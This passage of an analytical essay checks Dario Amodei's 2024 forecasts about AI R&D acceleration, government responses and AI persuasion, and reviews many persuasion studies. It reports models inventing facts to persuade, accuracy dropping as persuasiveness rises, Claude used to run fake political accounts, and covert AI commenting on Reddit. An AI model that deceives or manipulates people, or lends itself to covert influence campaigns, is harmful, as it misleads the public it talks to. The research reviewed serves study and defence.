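Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and worked out how much AI would have to be speeding up its staff's work. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra put the current figure at around ten, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

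These numbers depend heavily on the simple model behind them. But if they are even roughly right, anyone who stole Anthropic's best AI model and had enough chips to run it would get the massive boost described in the 2023 guess.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a revised stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build, which the policy allows it to count. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

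If Anthropic had kept its old scale, it might well have been announcing ASL-4 security around now, near the middle of Amodei's window. Even that would be only modest evidence of foresight, because he worded the forecast so weakly. He also described a model that could survive in the wild, not one that sped up research at Anthropic.

### The political expectations

Amodei linked the levels to politics by imagining a frightening demonstration, perhaps in 2025, that would bring companies and governments together. By Anthropic's own account, this mostly didn't happen. It wrote in February 2026 that using its thresholds to build consensus "did not play out in practice", though it saw some effect. Anthropic had activated safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, which is a weak argument for making everyone else act. Washington had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness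 and growth. California, New York and the European Union have started requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, without a frightening demonstration to prompt them.

He also expected government to take a role at around ASL-4, and in 2026 it did. Its strongest step came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government reversed this within three weeks, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. A June executive order had also set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see top models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The timing fits Amodei's expectation quite well, since the government stepped in as models were approaching his description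 of ASL-4.

His remark that a one-year stop in 2027 was "probably feasible" has held up least well. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a ninth of a year, and one company's delay to one stage of training is much less than a stop. Amodei no longer seems to believe in a longer stop. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project,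 wants a pause as soon as possible and an international deal to extend it. Its forecasters estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

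## AI persuasion since April 2024

Amodei gave no firm deadlines when he discussed persuasion, but later evidence bears on several things he and Klein said. Amodei reported that Anthropic's best model had nearly matched human writers at changing people's minds, and that it did best when allowed to lie. Klein predicted that long, personalised conversations would work far better than a single essay, and Amodei completely agreed. Amodei also worried about the use of AI in political campaigns and foreign disinformation, and that in a few years someone might use it to build a religion. He hoped that AI could help people defend themselves.

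### What Anthropic had measured

Three days before the interview came out, Anthropic published the experiment as *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The researchers picked 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Human writers and several Claude models then wrote arguments of about 250 words for the claims, and the most persuasive human writer earned a bonus. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated the claim again. The study had 3,832 participants.

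The human arguments moved readers most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus wasn't statistically significant. Within each class of model, every new generation was more persuasive than the last. The effects were small, and most readers moved by one point or not at all.

Opus's score was an average over four different instructions, one of which let it invent facts and sources. That instruction worked best overall, and Amodei recalled that it put Opus just above the human writers. When it stuck to the truth, Opus was therefore a little further behind the human writers than in the headline result. The human writers weren't experts in persuasion, as Amodei told Klein. He also called the test "very constrained", so his account of the experiment was accurate.

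### Conversation and personalisation

Klein, who called himself a persuasion professional, thought the essay test had left out everything that would make AI radical. He imagined a campaign giving an AI people's search histories and letting it talk with each person for as long as it took to persuade them.

An early test didn't support Amodei. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 tried to persuade about 3,700 Americans on immigration or the place of teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to them, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model. Opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message.

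A much larger study found the opposite. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. They measured the persuasion effect as the average difference in opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people the AI tried to persuade and a control group. A 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and the effect of a conversation with the same model was about 3 points larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation was 3.6 points larger.

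Argyle and colleagues could have detected a gap of 2 points, so sample size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. They tested an older model on two of the more bitterly contested issues in American politics, and either the model or the choice of issues might explain it. The bigger study covers far more issues and models, so it deserves more weight.

Personalisation has done much less than Klein expected. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paired 900 people with either a human or GPT-4 for ten-minute debates. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and party. When GPT-4 had those facts, its odds of bringing the participant closer to its side were 81 percent higher than those of a human without them, but it had no clear advantage when it lacked them too.

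*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with the facts was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them (P = 0.07). The original article had reported a significant difference because of a calculation error, which made the evidence for microtargeting look stronger than it was.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the benefit of personalisation much more precisely and found that it added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. No method of personalisation they tried added more than one point. They gave the models demographic details and people's own explanations of their views, but nothing as revealing as a search history, so Klein's exact scenario remains untested.

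The evidence is also mixed on his idea that AI would gain from going back "over and over again". Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a ten-question quiz while a persuader pushed them towards particular answers, some right and some wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for success. Claude's lead over the humans began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question.

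Claude's influence fell when it argued for wrong answers, but didn't fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Once people had seen through one of its false arguments, they followed its advice 60 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. Long contact with an AI may therefore help people learn to distrust it, provided they can tell when it is wrong, which is easier with a trivia question than with immigration policy.

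Klein was right that conversation persuades better than an essay, but "far more" overstates an advantage of about 50%. Personalisation has contributed very little of that advantage.

### From amateur writers to champion debaters

In 2024 Anthropic's best model was about as persuasive as ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted people's views by 4.6 points more.

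The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 debaters and laypeople in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

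The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Humans can't close the speed gap with practice, but the result also means that the AI's advantage depends on a medium where people will read that much text.

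The evidence on persuasion only weakly supports Amodei's faith in scale. Around the time of the interview, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) tested single messages on 25,982 Americans and found that the messages' persuasiveness was already close to a ceiling, so larger models would add little. Scale helps more in conversation, but other changes help as much or more. The table shows how much each change added in the 2025 *Science* study.

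| Change | Added persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, trained differently | 3.5 points |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Ten times more computing power for pretraining | 1.6 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

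Choosing among drafts made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need access to the strongest model or the budget to train one. This supports Amodei's point that Anthropic could ban political persuasion on its own models but couldn't stop everyone else.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction about facts and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models substantially less so.

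### Whether lying helps

Amodei told Klein that false claims tend to come in clumsy prose, a useful rule of thumb that AI breaks. Anthropic found that arguments with invented evidence were the most persuasive, which suggested that lying might even be an advantage.

Later experiments mostly don't support that. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims as true and none as false. An AI can apparently be very persuasive while being honest, even with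 people known for ignoring evidence.

Models become less accurate as they become more persuasive, even without being told to lie. They are more persuasive when they make more claims, but when told to produce many facts, they get a larger share wrong. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 62 percent accurate when it was told to argue from information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

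In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought it had made things up. They also found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

People resist false arguments better when a question has a definite answer. In Liu and colleagues' quiz study, participants went along with Claude 89 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46 percent when it argued for the wrong one. Its false arguments still cut participants' accuracy from 70 percent to 55, while those of paid humans cut it to 62. Amodei was right to worry that AI could be just as fluent when it was wrong, but the specific finding that deception works best has not held up well.

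### Campaigns and foreign disinformation

The experiments closest to a real campaign took place around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Bailey and Torres report that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). That is more than television advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai note that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

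Chen and colleagues directly compared chatbots with advertising. A 30- to 60-second video raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with a chatbot raised it by about 20 points. The typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign can show a video to people who aren't interested, but a chatbot conversation requires them to keep replying.

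Laboratory effects of 10 points or more may not carry over to an election, mainly because the researchers paid their participants, and in the 2026 debater study the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign would have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them.

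Still, AI can change what people do as well as what they say. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more than a control group. Those who talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, gave about 7p more. The sums were tiny, and four and a half months later neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

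Field evidence is scarce, partly because it is unethical to test AI persuasion on people without their knowledge. Researchers at the University of Zurich did so in 2024 and 2025, posting AI-written comments on Reddit's Change My View forum without telling its users. Their draft reported that the AI changed people's minds several times as often as human commenters did, but they abandoned plans to publish after the forum's moderators exposed the experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics the AI used. The forum's users go there to have their views challenged, so the draft's finding might not apply to voters in general, even if it is sound.

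Covert influence operations have used AI since at least May 2024, when OpenAI reported that it had shut down five with links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. OpenAI said none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation in which Claude helped run more than 100 fake political accounts, deciding when each should comment or share. None of that content went viral. These operations mostly used AI to produce posts and manage accounts, the kind of persuasion in which AI has the smallest advantage.

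Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Amodei told Klein that "maybe we already have to worry" about campaigns, and he was right that they would use AI. None of this evidence shows that AI persuasion has changed the result of an election.

### A religion built with AI

Amodei called this one of his "more sci-fi" worries and placed it "a few years from now". Something like a parody of it happened within months. The artist Andy Ayrey had copies of Claude 3 Opus, the model used in Anthropic's experiment, talk to each other, and they produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme. Ayrey's chatbot, Truth Terminal, promoted the idea on social media. In October 2024 a cryptocurrency named after the meme reached a value of hundreds of millions of dollars. Speculators bought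 it, but there is little sign that anyone believed in the religion.

Other cases were more sincere and less planned. In 2025 some chatbot users began sharing mystical texts about spirals, recursion and awakened AI, a trend observers called Spiralism. These users seem to have drifted into it through long private conversations, without a founder directing them. In early 2026 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote scriptures for a lobster-themed faith called Crustafarianism, though people may have prompted some of the agents to do so.

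Amodei imagined a person deliberately using AI to win converts, and none of these cases quite fits that description. Ayrey's project was deliberate but involved no religious faith. Spiralism involved some faith, though nobody set out to create it. AI produced the texts easily, but a religion also needs followers who stay, and the persuasion experiments give little reason to think that AI is good at producing lasting commitment.

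### Defences

Amodei hoped that AI could strengthen people's "skepticism and reasoning faculties", but admitted that he had no clear idea how. The most promising result so far came from a written warning, which doesn't need AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some participants read a short paragraph before they talked to a chatbot. It warned that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively.

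Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the AI's influence by about 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference beyond the general warning. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall, so they seem to have made people more careful with this kind of conversation in particular.

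A warning only helps people who receive it, and the operator of a fake account will not give one. Nobody yet knows how long the protection lasts, or whether people would stop reading the warning after seeing it many times. The warnings might also weaken useful persuasion, but Orchinik and Rand did not test this.

The conspiracy experiment comes closer to what Amodei had in mind, because the AI itself gave people better reasons to doubt something false. A follow-up by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found a similar result with beliefs that have lasted for centuries. His hope was reasonable, though it depends on people choosing to talk to an honest AI about the things they are most likely to be wrong about.

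### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Anthropic never included persuasion in ASL-4, although Amodei had thought it probably would. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic says in the policy that it wants it to focus on catastrophic risks, and that it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The policy mentions manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do to its users or overseers. It has no threshold for a model that a campaign or a government could use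 to persuade the public.

In April 2025 OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, leaving the problem to its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. It had tracked the category since December 2023 and had rated GPT-4o "medium" on it, the model's only rating above "low". Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

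There is a decent case for leaving persuasion out of these frameworks, which exist for catastrophes. An effect that shrinks from 13 points to 2 within a year is hard to compare with a pathogen. But the experiments measured one conversation with one stranger, while more than a billion people now use chatbots, many of them every week. A small bias in what those chatbots argue for could matter more than any single campaign, and a company's rules for its customers wouldn't cover a bias that the company itself introduced.
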